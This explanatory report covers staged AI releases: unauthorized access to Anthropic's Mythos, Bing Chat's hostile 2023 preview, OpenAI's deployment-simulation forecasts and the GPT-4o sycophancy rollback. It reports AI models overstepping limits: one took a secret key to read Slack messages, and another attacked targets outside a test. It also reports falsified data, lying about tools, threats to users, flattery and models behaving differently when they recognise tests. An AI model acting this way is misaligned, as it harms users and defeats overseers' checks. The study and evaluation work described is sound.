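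Fortune (2026) compared this with OpenAI's decision to hold back GPT-2, made when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, still worked there. But OpenAI had wanted time to study a danger it was unsure of, while Anthropic had seen the danger in its own tests and wanted to give other companies time to repair their software. Anthropic set no end date for the restriction. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* reports that Anthropic published a 244-page account of the model's tests without announcing any plan to sell the model, which it had not done with any earlier model.

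Anthropic had already lost control of the announcement in March, when a misconfigured content-management system, the software behind its website, left details of the unreleased model in a database that anyone could read. Fortune found the details and reported them. MediaPost's *Anthropic's Legal Wins, IPO, Next-Gen 'Mythos' Leap* reports that Anthropic blamed "human error" and acknowledged that the model was a "step change". The leak gave nobody access to Mythos, but people who hunt for unreleased models learned from it that there was one worth finding, weeks before the partners were in place.

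### Outsiders in a vendor's environment

Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that unauthorized users had soon gained access to Claude Mythos Preview, but Anthropic confirmed much less. The story, published on 21 April, relied on documents and on one person who asked not to be named for fear of reprisal.

| Question | Anthropic's statement | Bloomberg's source and evidence |
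|---|---|---|
| Did outsiders use the model? | The company was investigating a report that they had. | Yes, a handful of members of a private online forum. |
| How did they get in? | The report concerned the environment of one outside vendor. | They combined one member's access as a contractor with information from another company's data breach. |
| For how long? | It gave no dates. | From 7 April until at least 21 April. |
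| What did they do? | It gave no details. | They used the model regularly, but not for cybersecurity. |
| How far did they get? | Anthropic had no evidence of activity beyond the vendor's environment. | They may also have reached other Anthropic models. |

SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that the group backed its account with screenshots and a live demonstration. The demonstration is strong evidence that the group had access that day. The claims about the first day and about what the group did with the model are weaker, because they come from someone close to the group. Techopedia's *Anthropic’s Locked-Down Mythos Model Hit by Access Claim* cites people familiar with the matter as saying that the activity seemed to involve an outside development platform, not the API that ordinary customers use.

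The group said it was just curious, according to The Next Web. But Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos* reports that the group's members gave the model simple jobs, such as making websites, so that Anthropic would not notice them. If so, they expected the company to watch for hacking requests, which may have deterred them from making any. This would be a benefit of hosting a model, since people with their own copies of LLaMA had no such monitoring to worry about. It would also mean that a patient intruder could keep access for weeks by making only ordinary requests.

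Hosting a model lets its developer find and remove intruders, but only if someone checks for them. Anthropic said it was investigating "a report", which suggests that it learned of the group from outside, two weeks after the launch. IANS Research's *Unauthorized Users Have Already Gained Access to Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) described the group's methods as ordinary and well known, and the episode as a sign of the lasting risk from vendors and contractors. Even a developer that chooses its partners carefully can let in outsiders through a firm it hired for other work.

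Jungco's *Unauthorized Group Gains Access to Anthropic’s Mythos AI* described the investigation as still under way in April. Anthropic does not appear to have published its findings since, or to have said when the group lost access or whether contractors now work under different rules. In June it said that every new Glasswing partner would have to meet its security requirements before getting the model. This requirement covers the organisations in the programme, but the group had reportedly gained access through a contractor.

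Other companies' software was still a way into Anthropic's systems six months later. *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems in 12 Hours, Report Says* (Abdullahi, 2026) reported that in October outside researchers used AI agents to get into the company's business systems through third-party software in under 12 hours. They reached some sales, personnel and IT data, including internal messages and pay details, according to AiSeek's *Internal system access path found in under 12 hours* (2026). Anthropic said that they did not reach any weights, source code or customer conversations. It also said that its monitoring had detected some of the activity before the researchers reported it, and that it closed the access the same day. That is much faster than the two weeks or more in April, but the systems were different, so the comparison is weak evidence of whether Anthropic now watches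 its models' vendors more closely.

### What the defenders achieved

On the day Bloomberg published its story, Mozilla said it had used Mythos Preview to find and fix 271 vulnerabilities in its Firefox browser. Anthropic had used the model to find a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports both examples in *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos*. In June a US official said Mythos had also found vulnerabilities in classified government systems when the government had the model attack its defences as a test, according to Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s Mythos found flaws in classified US systems during a government test*.

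By 2 June the first 50 or so partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). The company then added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, many in fields the first group had barely covered, such as power, water and healthcare. It estimated that a major attack on the software of most partners could affect more than 100 million people.

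Finding a flaw protects no one until somebody fixes it and users install the fix. Anthropic wrote that checking, reporting and patching had become the bottleneck, and its June post has no figure for how many of the 10,000 flaws the partners had fixed. Mozilla's 271 are more convincing for that reason, although there are far fewer of them. Some of the flaws might also have been found without Mythos, since Tom's Hardware notes that older models can find many of the same bugs, though more slowly.

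### Whether a leaky limit still buys time

David Lindner, chief information security officer at the software firm Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the breach "was bound to happen". He thought that thousands of people had access through the partner companies, and that every addition made a leak more likely. Solaiman and colleagues had given the same warning about GPT-2's partners in 2019. Lindner also concluded that if a random online group could get in, China already had. He offered no evidence for this, and the group was not quite random, since it included a contractor. But defenders would be unwise to assume that China had not gained access.

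The Next Web judged that the breach undermined the logic of the programme "without entirely defeating it", which seems right. Everyone would have had the model on 7 April without the limit, instead of only the partners, a handful of uninvited users and perhaps some undetected intruders. The limit kept out nearly all ordinary criminals, who are numerous and would mostly have waited for a public release. It did less against a capable and determined attacker, who needs only one way in and one unpatched flaw. If the people on the forum had been such attackers, they would have had two weeks with the model while Mozilla was still working on Firefox.

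The length of the head start the programme could give defenders depended mainly on Anthropic's competitors. In June Anthropic expected many other companies to have models of this class within 6 to 12 months, possibly without safeguards against misuse. Counting from April, that would give defenders roughly 8 to 14 months. A few outsiders using a hosted model do not shorten the head start by much, because they cannot pass the model on. If the weights of Mythos Preview had leaked as LLaMA's did, the head start would have ended within days.

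A small programme also keeps out people who need the model. Anthropic wrote that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced cyber tools, but in June about 200 organisations had access to Mythos Preview. A hospital's software supplier outside the programme had to wait for somebody else to find the flaws in its software. Each new member brings more defenders but also another possible leak, so the best size depends on how quickly the developer can spot an intruder. A developer that can do so within hours can admit many partners, but even 50 may be too many if it finds out only when a reporter calls two weeks later.

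Anthropic has since widened access. It offers the public the same class of model as Claude Fable, with safeguards that block or limit risky requests, and keeps the less restricted version for vetted security teams and biologists. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* sets out the terms for the current version. By default, the company stores customers' requests and the model's answers for 30 days for safety monitoring, which would let it trace an intruder after the fact. But some vetted security customers already had an agreement that Anthropic would store nothing, and they may keep it for now. If an outsider got in through one of them, Anthropic would have far fewer records to investigate.

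## Behaviour that small trials missed: Bing Chat

A developer can learn too little from a limited release even if it keeps out every uninvited outsider, because the testers may be too few, or too unlike later users, to run into the faults that matter. Microsoft had been testing chat features in India since late 2020 before it opened Bing Chat, a chatbot built into its search engine, to a larger group in February 2023. Within days, users were publishing conversations in which the chatbot scolded them, threatened its critics or, in one case, declared its love.

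### What a clean trial can rule out

Suppose testers hold n conversations with a new model and none goes wrong. If each conversation fails independently with probability p, the chance of this is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is 5 per cent when p is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians therefore treat 3/n as the 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate. After 10,000 conversations without a failure, the model could still fail in 3 out of every 10,000, or 300 times a day in a service with a million daily conversations.

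The true number may be far lower, even zero, but the trial is too small to show that. The developer would need three million conversations without a failure, or three days of traffic at full scale, to lower the bound to one failure a day. Trials the size of a small release stage cannot rule out rare faults in a very large service.

The bound also holds only if somebody would notice any failure in the trial, and if the testers' conversations are a random sample of the later ones. Real trials often break the second condition. In an invented example, a chatbot never fails in short conversations but fails in one long conversation out of ten. Testers mostly ask a question, rate the answer and move on, so only 5 of their 10,000 conversations are long. There is a 59 per cent chance that all 5 go well. If they do, the developer calculates a maximum of 300 failures a day. After the launch, bored or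 curious people keep talking, one conversation in a hundred is long, and the chatbot fails 1,000 times a day. The calculation was correct for people who behave like the testers. A trial with only 100 conversations, all of them long, would almost certainly have caught the fault.

Conversations can also fail to be independent of each other. Ten thousand conversations held by 50 people mostly reflect the habits of those 50. Users also change their behaviour after a launch, because they read about a strange answer and try to get one themselves.

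### The preview of February 2023

On 7 February 2023, Microsoft (2023) announced that the new Bing was "available in preview now". The company gave access to what it called a select set of people, in more than 169 countries, and planned to add more later. According to Windows Central's *Bing Chat now supports 15 chats per session and 150 per day*, Microsoft set no limit on how long they could chat.

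Fortune (2023) reported an exchange that soon spread, in which a user asked Bing when *Avatar: The Way of Water* was showing in Blackpool, England. Bing answered that the film was not out yet because its release date was 16 December 2022. It correctly gave the current date as 12 February 2023 but claimed that this came before December 2022. It then insisted that the year was 2022, suggested that the user's phone might have a virus and wrote, "You have not been a good user."

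Kevin Roose, a technology columnist at the New York Times, chatted with Bing for two hours. According to a later article in Fortune (2023), the chatbot told him that its name was Sydney (Microsoft's code name for it), that it wanted to escape the confines of a search engine, and that it was in love with him. It also told him that he was not happily married. The conversation left Roose "deeply unsettled", Mollman (2023) reported. When a writer for Tom's Hardware asked the chatbot about its bad press, it named two people it said had "harmed" it, wrote that it was willing to harm its enemies, and said it wanted to sue several publications for libel.

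Microsoft gave its own account of the first week in a post in its series *The new Bing & Edge*. Users had given a thumbs up to 71 per cent of the AI-written answers they rated. But in sessions of 15 or more questions, Bing could become repetitive or depart from the tone its designers wanted. Microsoft suspected that long conversations confused the model about which question it was answering, and that the model tended to copy users' tone. The company thought most users would never see this because it took a lot of prompting. It also said people were using the chat for social entertainment, which it "didn't fully envision".

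Conversation length explains Roose's two-hour exchange well, but it explains the Avatar exchange less well, since that one went wrong at the first answer. The 71 per cent of positive ratings is weak evidence in either direction, because the average would hardly move if one conversation in a thousand turned hostile. OpenAI's A/B tests of GPT-4o in 2025 had the same weakness.

### From no limit to five turns, then twenty

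Microsoft kept the chatbot available but announced, in its next post in *The new Bing & Edge* series, a cap of 5 turns per session and 50 per day, counting one question and its answer as a turn. After the fifth turn, users had to start a new topic, which removed the earlier conversation from the model's input.

Microsoft wrote that the vast majority of users found their answers within 5 turns, and that only about 1 per cent of conversations had 50 or more messages. It presented this as a sign that few people would miss the long sessions. But 50 messages are about 25 turns, and Microsoft had noticed trouble at 15 questions. At least one conversation in a hundred had therefore reached the length where the chatbot was known to misbehave, which is a lot for a product meant for everyone who searches the web.

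The cap was crude and annoyed people, but Microsoft could impose it quickly, without knowing exactly why the model went wrong. Before the end of February, Microsoft raised it to 6 turns per session and 60 per day and wrote that it intended to bring back longer chats, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft raises chat limits on Bing, plans to increase cap even further*. On 8 March the limits went up to 10 and 120. Yusuf Mehdi, a Microsoft vice president, said steady engineering progress had given the company the confidence to expand the testing, according to Digital Trends. The limits then rose to 15 and 150, and by the end of March to 20 and 200, according to Tech Newsday's *Microsoft increases Bing Chat’s session limit* (2023).

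Microsoft had, in effect, begun to stage the release by conversation length. That would have been a good plan from the start, because each increase exposed a little more of the conditions in which the fault appeared and left time to react. The final increase went past the 15 questions in the original diagnosis, so Microsoft must by then have been relying on changes to the model or its instructions, not just the cap. Digital Trends' *Microsoft may have ignored warnings about Bing Chat’s unhinged responses* later described the chatbot as much improved since its release. Microsoft published no rate of hostile conversations before or after, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the improvement came from the repairs and how much from users losing interest in provoking it.

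Microsoft defended the preview as the only way to find such problems. "You can't build the perfect product in a lab," Mehdi had told Axios that February. NYU Stern's *Turmoil at OpenAI Points to Dangers of Testing Generative Artificial Intelligence* quoted the remark as an example of companies testing on the public. In May Microsoft (2023) called learning from the preview critical to its ability to admit more users. The defence has some merit, because a limited group found the behaviour and Microsoft restricted the chatbot before opening it to everybody. But someone had already complained of the same behaviour before February, which weakens the defence.

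### Complaints from India

On 23 November 2022, a week before OpenAI launched ChatGPT, a user in India wrote on a Microsoft support forum that a new chat mode in Bing was rude. The chatbot had argued with the user, become fixated on an imaginary battle between its creator and someone called Sophia, and written, "I do not need or want your feedback." Three months later, Willison (2023) drew attention to the thread in *This AI chatbot "Sidney" is misbehaving* and found that it showed all the misbehaviour American users had just discovered. Microsoft's forum has since gone offline, but an archived copy of the thread remains.

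According to Semafor, the chatbot also told a user in the Indian trial that she was "irrelevant and doomed". Another user wrote that Microsoft should remove the bot or fix it completely. The customer service representative who answered on the forum did not seem to know about the trial, and asked whether this was "a Bing issue".

Mikhail Parakhin, who ran Microsoft's web services, wrote in February 2023 that Sydney had been running in several markets for a year with "literally zero negative feedback of this type". He later conceded that his team seemed to have missed some complaints. Microsoft told Semafor that it had begun the Indian trial in late 2020 with earlier models and that what it learned had informed the new preview.

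Microsoft was evidently looking for wrong answers rather than insults. In a news story that Picciano reposted on a City University of New York blog, Jordi Ribas, who led Bing, explained why the company had held the chatbot back. It had obtained OpenAI's GPT-3.5 more than a year earlier and soon decided that the model was not accurate enough for search. In November 2022 the technology still gave too many wrong answers. A team that judges a search engine by its accuracy may well record an insult as a bad answer, or not record it at all.

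### Whether the safety board approved the trial

Microsoft and OpenAI had a joint Deployment Safety Board to review powerful models before release. Microsoft has written that the companies established the board's processes in 2021 and used them to review several models, including GPT-4.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former governance researcher at OpenAI, told the New York Times in June 2024 that he had heard Microsoft did not get this board's approval for a version of Bing it was quietly testing in India in 2022. Some OpenAI employees believed that version contained GPT-4, which OpenAI had not yet released. Kokotajlo said the board then learned of the tests from reports that Bing was acting strangely towards users, and did nothing to stop the wider launch.

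Frank Shaw, a Microsoft spokesperson, disputed this, saying that the Indian tests had not used GPT-4 or any other OpenAI model. He said Microsoft first released technology based on GPT-4 in early 2023, after a predecessor of the safety board had reviewed and approved it.

In April 2026 the New Yorker published an investigation by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz that supported Kokotajlo on the main points. Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims* summarises it. OpenAI had reportedly advised against the test, and Microsoft went ahead without clearance from the board. Tasha McCauley, who sat on OpenAI's own board of directors, heard of it informally after a meeting where chief executive Sam Altman had not mentioned it. Jacob Hilton, then a researcher at OpenAI, said the breach had been "kind of completely ignored". According to Madhyamam, Microsoft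 confirmed after the investigation appeared that it had tested GPT-4 on Bing in India.

If that is right, Shaw's denial has lost its main support. An approval in early 2023 would not cover a test in 2022 either. Minutes of the safety board would show whether it approved the trial, but neither company has published any. On the evidence so far, Microsoft probably ran the trial without the board's approval.

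### Missed or unread

The behaviour appeared during the Indian trial. At least two users described it on a public Microsoft forum, one of them eleven weeks before the February launch. Anyone who had read Roose's column would have recognised their descriptions. Microsoft had no way to pass reports from that forum to the people who decided on the launch.

It is less clear how alarming the complaints should have looked at the time. Nobody outside Microsoft knows how many people in India used the chatbot or how long they talked to it. If one in 200 people who received a hostile reply posted about it, two posts would imply 400 such conversations. If nearly everyone posted, there were very few, and a company with millions of users might reasonably have overlooked them. Microsoft's chat logs from 2022 would show how many there were. Semafor's reporter thought executives could be forgiven for missing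 a few forum posts, but not for being surprised, since Microsoft had taken another chatbot offline in 2016 after less than 24 hours because it was posting racist messages.

Parakhin's year without complaints was also a weak argument because the trial started with earlier models. If Microsoft switched to GPT-4 during 2022, the clean conversations from before the switch should not have counted towards GPT-4's record. It is not publicly known which model wrote the insults in November.

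Some people had apparently read the warnings. Kokotajlo's account of the safety board suggests this, as does a Wall Street Journal report, cited by Digital Trends, that OpenAI had warned Microsoft before the launch about "inaccurate or bizarre" responses. If the report is right, Microsoft launched even though a smaller stage had already shown the problems that a larger one would.

### Forecasts from old conversations

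Developers can make trial conversations more realistic by reusing real ones. OpenAI described a method for this in June 2026, in a paper by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, and in a shorter account, *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment*. The researchers take recent ChatGPT conversations with the current model, remove details that identify the user, and cut each one off after one of the user's messages. The unreleased model writes the next reply, and another model checks it for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as hateful content or false claims about using a tool. The researchers use the share of bad replies to forecast how often the model will misbehave once released. After the release, they run the same checks on real traffic to measure the forecast's error.

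They tried this on three releases, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, using about 1.3 million conversations. They revised the GPT-5.4 forecasts once after the model came out, but finalised them before looking at the outcomes. The table gives some of the results for GPT-5.4, in cases per 100,000 replies.

| Misbehaviour | Actual rate, GPT-5.2 | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Actual rate, GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
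| Lying about tools | 65 | 198 | 207 |
| Hateful content | 18 | 25 | 39 |
| Sexual content | 89 | 92 | 110 |
| Fabricated facts | 268 | 127 | 322 |
| Calculator hacking | 11 | 1.7 | 35 |

Across the three releases, the median forecast was off by a factor of 1.5. The method correctly predicted that GPT-5.4 would lie about its tools about three times as often as its predecessor. It failed on calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. The method predicted a steep fall, but the rate tripled, to 21 times the predicted level.

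A developer could also assume that a new model will misbehave as often as the last one. Overall, the simulation did no better than this assumption. It was more accurate in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse. It did better where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and was more accurate in 8 of those 11 categories. These are the cases that matter for a release decision, because a forecast of no change gives no warning.

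OpenAI's usual tests, which consist of difficult conversations chosen because earlier models had handled them badly, did worse than the simulation. The rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 for 13 types of forbidden content. The usual tests correctly predicted the direction of the change for 7 of them, while the simulation did so for 12.

Williams and colleagues also found that most of the largest errors came from technical differences between the test setup and the live service, and a smaller part from changes in what users wrote. With a perfect setup, the worst error for GPT-5.4 would have been a factor of about 2.5. This is encouraging for staged release because it suggests that how people use ChatGPT today is a fairly good guide to how they will use the next version.

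The method would have helped Microsoft less, because Bing Chat was a new kind of product in February 2023, with no comparable traffic to replay, and people used it in ways its makers had not foreseen. The method also tests only one reply at a time, with all the earlier replies written by the old model. Bing's worst conversations developed over many turns, as each strange reply became part of the model's input for the next one. In early experiments, Williams and colleagues saw no meaningful gain from simulating several turns, but that may only mean that the GPT-5 models rarely go wrong in this way. Their sample also left out business customers, conversations with attached files, people who had not allowed OpenAI to use their data, and ChatGPT's Temporary Chats, which people may well use for requests they want to keep private.

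OpenAI does not expect the method to measure anything that happens in fewer than one in 200,000 messages. At a billion messages a day, a fault just below that rate would occur almost 5,000 times a day. A failure that happens once in ten million conversations has about a 10 per cent chance of appearing in a simulation of one million.

Even a large sample of real use can miss rare misbehaviour. After the release of GPT-5.4, the researchers searched about 700,000 samples of ChatGPT traffic for new kinds of misbehaviour and found none. They assumed that they would reliably notice a new kind only if it appeared at least ten times, and they allowed for up to ten different kinds. This gave a bound of about 20/n, or 29 cases in a million, instead of 3/n. The 20/n bound is more realistic for any trial in which people might overlook a single odd conversation, as Microsoft did in India.

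Outsiders can make forecasts without a developer's private data, but they are less accurate. Williams and colleagues repeated the exercise with 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. These forecasts were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts based on recent private data.

### Replaying the work of coding agents

A coding agent's work is harder to replay because the agent reads files, runs commands and changes things as it goes. An unreleased model that repeated this on live systems could do the damage the test was meant to predict. OpenAI therefore has a second model imitate the tools' responses, and gives it access to a copy of the code as it was at the time.

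Before releasing GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, OpenAI replayed 54,218 tasks that its staff had given to Codex, its coding agent. Astra and the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol each completed the last step of every task, and an automated monitor rated the results from 0 to 4. A 3 means behaviour that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting stored data without asking. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Astra received 34 ratings of 3 and Sol received 73, and neither received a 4. In one of Astra's 34 cases, a user had asked it to find out why notifications were arriving twice, and Astra took a secret access key from a running service and used it to read Slack messages.

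A difference as large as that between 34 and 73 is unlikely to arise by chance. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) cites it among the reasons for calling Astra better aligned than Sol. But Astra's rate of 0.063 per cent would still mean about 630 serious cases in a million tasks, and Astra searched for passwords and keys more often than Sol. OpenAI also warned that the result is a better guide to use by its own staff than by customers, who set different tasks. Counting the same ratings in Astra's real work would show how accurate the forecast was.

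### Tests that a model recognises

Bing's testers happened to differ from its later users. Newer models can also make a trial less representative if they recognise that they are being tested and behave differently. Williams and colleagues showed GPT-5.2 records of its own work and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. It identified between 98.9 and 100 per cent of conventional tests as tests, often from giveaways such as exam-style questions. It also mistook 5.4 per cent of real conversations for tests and classified 5.1 per cent of simulated conversations as tests.

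A model may be able to spot a test when asked without thinking about it unprompted. In a set of tests for scheming, GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that it was being evaluated in 27 per cent of cases, compared with 0.018 per cent in real use. Still, test recognition weakens any conclusion from a clean trial. Suppose a model passes 10,000 test conversations but recognises 99 per cent of them as tests. Only the other 100 show how it behaves when it does not recognise a test, so the upper bound on its failure rate rises from 0.03 to 3 per cent.

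Replaying real work reduces the problem, though less for Astra than for GPT-5.2. Astra's reasoning showed signs that it suspected a test in 9.6 per cent of the replayed coding tasks, compared with 2.8 per cent for Sol. The rate was 0.76 per cent in the original work, which several models had done. When OpenAI excluded every task in which either model's reasoning showed these signs, Astra still had about 57 per cent fewer serious ratings than Sol. This result is reassuring only to the extent that models write down their suspicions, and OpenAI found that Astra's written reasoning reveals less about its misbehaviour than that of earlier models.

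Apollo Research, a laboratory that tests models for deception, had three days to test a nearly final version of Astra. In a simulated research task, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, while Sol had done so in 36 of 100. But at the highest reasoning setting, about half of all Apollo's samples from Astra contained text showing awareness of being tested. Apollo concluded that, because of this awareness and the short testing time, the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence for or against Astra's alignment.

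Recognising a test can also make a model look worse than it is. The UK's AI Security Institute gave Astra difficult hacking exercises in a simulated environment where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. When the instructions did not mention the internet, Astra attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs, for example by trying to insert malicious code into other people's software. When the instructions ruled out the internet more explicitly, it attacked outside targets in 2 of 500 runs. Astra often considered that the environment might be fake, and sometimes correctly pointed out flaws in the simulation. If it attacked only because it recognised that the targets were not real, the results overstate the danger. But the institute noted that in earlier security incidents, other companies' models had described parts of a real environment as simulated before acting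 outside their limits.

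## Warnings that did not stop an update: GPT-4o and Grok in 2025

Microsoft launched Bing Chat in 2023 even though OpenAI had reportedly warned it about the chatbot's strange answers. Two years later, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, although its own testers felt uneasy about it. OpenAI withdrew the update within days because the chatbot flattered users and encouraged bad ideas, a fault known as sycophancy. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes a sycophantic model as one that single-mindedly pursues human approval, for example through "overly flattering or agreeable" answers.

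### Updates to a live model

Developers usually release a new model with a new name, an announcement and a system card. An update keeps the old name, so users may not notice that the developer has replaced the model. In its post-mortem *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2 May 2025), OpenAI counted five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in about a year.

OpenAI published system cards only for big launches. It tested for dangerous abilities, such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, only in models that might be at the frontier. It reserved red teaming, in which people attack a model to find its weaknesses, for those models and for risky new products. This makes sense for abilities, since adjusting a model's tone does not teach it to design a virus. But these updates largely changed how the model talked to people, and no formal test of that could block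 a launch.

The lighter checks applied to a product with 500 million weekly users, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement on the incident. OpenAI expected the April update to be fairly subtle, so it gave users little notice and few details.

### How useful changes added up to flattery

OpenAI updates a model by having it answer prompts, scoring the answers, and adjusting the weights so that high-scoring answers become more likely. The score combines several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. Engineers test many small changes separately, merge them into one model and then evaluate that model for launch.

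The April update combined changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory (what ChatGPT retains from earlier conversations) and fresher data. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI wrote that the changes had looked beneficial individually but together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. Memory sometimes made the sycophancy worse, though OpenAI had no evidence that it did so broadly.

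For the New York Times investigation *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. They give a simpler diagnosis, reporting that OpenAI's teams concluded they had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked. Retraining the model several times, leaving out a different change each time, would show how much the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings mattered compared with the other changes.

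The mathematics of this kind of training helps explain how several modest changes can have a large effect. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) studies a model whose user holds a false belief. Each possible answer y has a reward r(y), and ideal training multiplies the probability of y by a factor proportional to e^(βr(y)), where β measures how strongly training favors higher rewards. Agreement with the false belief becomes more common exactly when, among the answers the model would have given before training, those that agree have a higher average e^(βr) than those that don't. In the simplest case, where all agreeing answers earn the same reward and all correcting answers earn d points less, training multiplies the odds of agreement by e^(βd).

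Suppose, as an invented example with β = 1, that a model starts out agreeing with a user's bad idea 20 per cent of the time, and that the main reward signal favours correction by 3 points. Training cuts agreement to about 1 per cent. Three further changes each shift the reward 1.2 points towards agreement. Any one of them raises agreement to 4 per cent, which a team could easily miss or tolerate for the sake of better memory. Two raise it to 12 per cent. All three raise it to 31 per cent, because the reward now favours agreement. Testing the changes one by one would not reveal this combined effect, and testing the merged model would reveal it only if one of the tests measured flattery.

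Training can only amplify agreement that the original model already shows. When training is weak and the reward gap is fixed, Shapira and colleagues' formula gives the largest shift where the original model agreed about half the time, and almost none where it nearly always gave the same kind of answer. The shift is therefore probably small for most arithmetic and large for personal advice.

### What each check found

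OpenAI described four kinds of check on the merged model.

| Check | What it covered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Fixed sets of questions on mathematics, coding, chat and personality | Generally good |
| Safety evaluations | Mainly harm by malicious users, plus answers on subjects such as suicide and health | Nothing that blocked the launch |
| Expert testers | Long hands-on use, which staff call "vibe checks" | The behaviour "felt" slightly off |
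| A/B test | Thumbs, side-by-side preferences and usage among a small number of users | Users seemed to like it |

Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that engineers had made many versions of the update and chose the handful with the best intelligence and safety scores for the A/B test. Users preferred the answers from one version, known inside the company as HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily, according to four employees.

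Although the A/B test was the only check in the table that involved ordinary users, it was poor evidence that the update made them better off. OpenAI had trained the model partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and its A/B tests use the same kind of ratings to judge whether a model has improved. A model trained to get good ratings will do well on such a test, so the result was good evidence only that the training had worked as intended.

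None of the launch checks measured sycophancy, although it was a known risk. OpenAI's own rules for model behaviour, the Model Spec, already discouraged it, and Anthropic had built a test for it in 2022. OpenAI had researchers working on related problems, such as emotional reliance on the chatbot, but had not made their work part of the launch process. In March 2025, Sam Altman and other OpenAI leaders had received a series of odd emails from people who felt that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. Altman asked colleagues to look into it.

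OpenAI wrote that sycophancy "wasn't explicitly flagged" in hands-on testing, because some testers were more concerned about changes in tone and style. But according to The New York Times, a member of the Model Behavior team, which looks after ChatGPT's tone, said the team had thought something was off about HH, and three employees said it had set up a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy. Both accounts could be accurate if the team discussed the problem there but never put it into a formal test report. The messages in that channel would show how clear the warning was.

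OpenAI then had to decide whether to hold back an update that had good metrics but that some experienced testers disliked. It released the update, and later called this "the wrong call". Willison (2025), in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, a commentary with the same title as the post-mortem, thought the biggest mistake was overruling the testers on the basis of automated evaluations and A/B tests.

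The right decision was less obvious at the time than it is in hindsight. If the testers had also disliked several earlier updates that turned out fine, a product manager could reasonably have discounted their warning. Outsiders can't judge whether this happened unless OpenAI publishes the testers' earlier verdicts. Still, another week of testing would have done the company little harm, and the warning came from people it employed to notice this sort of fault.

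### The release and the rollback

OpenAI began the rollout on Thursday 24 April and finished it the next day, which left almost no time to learn from the first users before the update reached everyone. Altman announced on X that the update had "improved both intelligence and personality". Users started complaining right away. When one mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, ChatGPT replied that it had potential. Another user pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for encouragement to go hungry, which the chatbot gave, according to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, an article from DeepLearning.AI.

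OpenAI watched the reactions for two days and by Sunday was convinced that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation), and this quickly reduced the flattery. On Monday 28 April it began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours.

The complaints are consistent with the A/B test, because many people can mildly prefer a flattering chatbot while a minority finds it unbearable. Social media mostly reflects that minority, whose reactions have little effect on a test average.

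The rollback did not end the sycophancy. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI went back to GG, a version from late March, because returning to an older one would have lost gains in mathematics, science and coding. Altman had just admitted that "the last couple of" updates had made the chatbot too sycophantic, and GG was one of them. OpenAI publicly described GG as having "more balanced" behaviour, which was true only in comparison with HH.

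The New York Times found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises while talking to ChatGPT. Nine of them went to hospital and three died. The cases are spread over months, and HH was live for about four days, so it can't account for most of them. By withdrawing HH, OpenAI reversed only the most conspicuous part of a longer problem. Its investigators were looking for fraud, influence operations and child exploitation at the time, and did not yet search conversations for signs of distress.

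### Why approval can rise as advice gets worse

People rate an answer seconds after reading it, long before they see the results of any advice in it. Someone who asks whether to put their savings into a cafe may well give an enthusiastic reply a thumbs up. If the cafe fails a year later, they are unlikely to find the old conversation and change their rating. A system trained on these ratings therefore learns much more about whether people like the advice when they read it than about how it turns out. OpenAI gave a similar explanation in its first statement, saying it had focused too much on "short-term feedback".

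Experiments suggest that people like being agreed with. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), participants rated a sycophantic model's answers 9 per cent higher in quality than a non-sycophantic model's, both when they imagined a situation and when they chatted with the model live. They also thought the sycophantic model was more capable and more honest, so flattery may make people less inclined to check the advice.

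*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) gives reasons to doubt that users always prefer a more flattering chatbot. Its 1,500 participants faced decisions such as how to invest or how much money to share with a stranger. They first said which way they were leaning, then talked to an ordinary chatbot, one instructed to be more sycophantic, or no chatbot. Participants rated the more sycophantic chatbot 0.07 points less useful than the ordinary one on a five-point scale and were 1.5 percentage points less willing to use it again, a difference at the edge of statistical significance.

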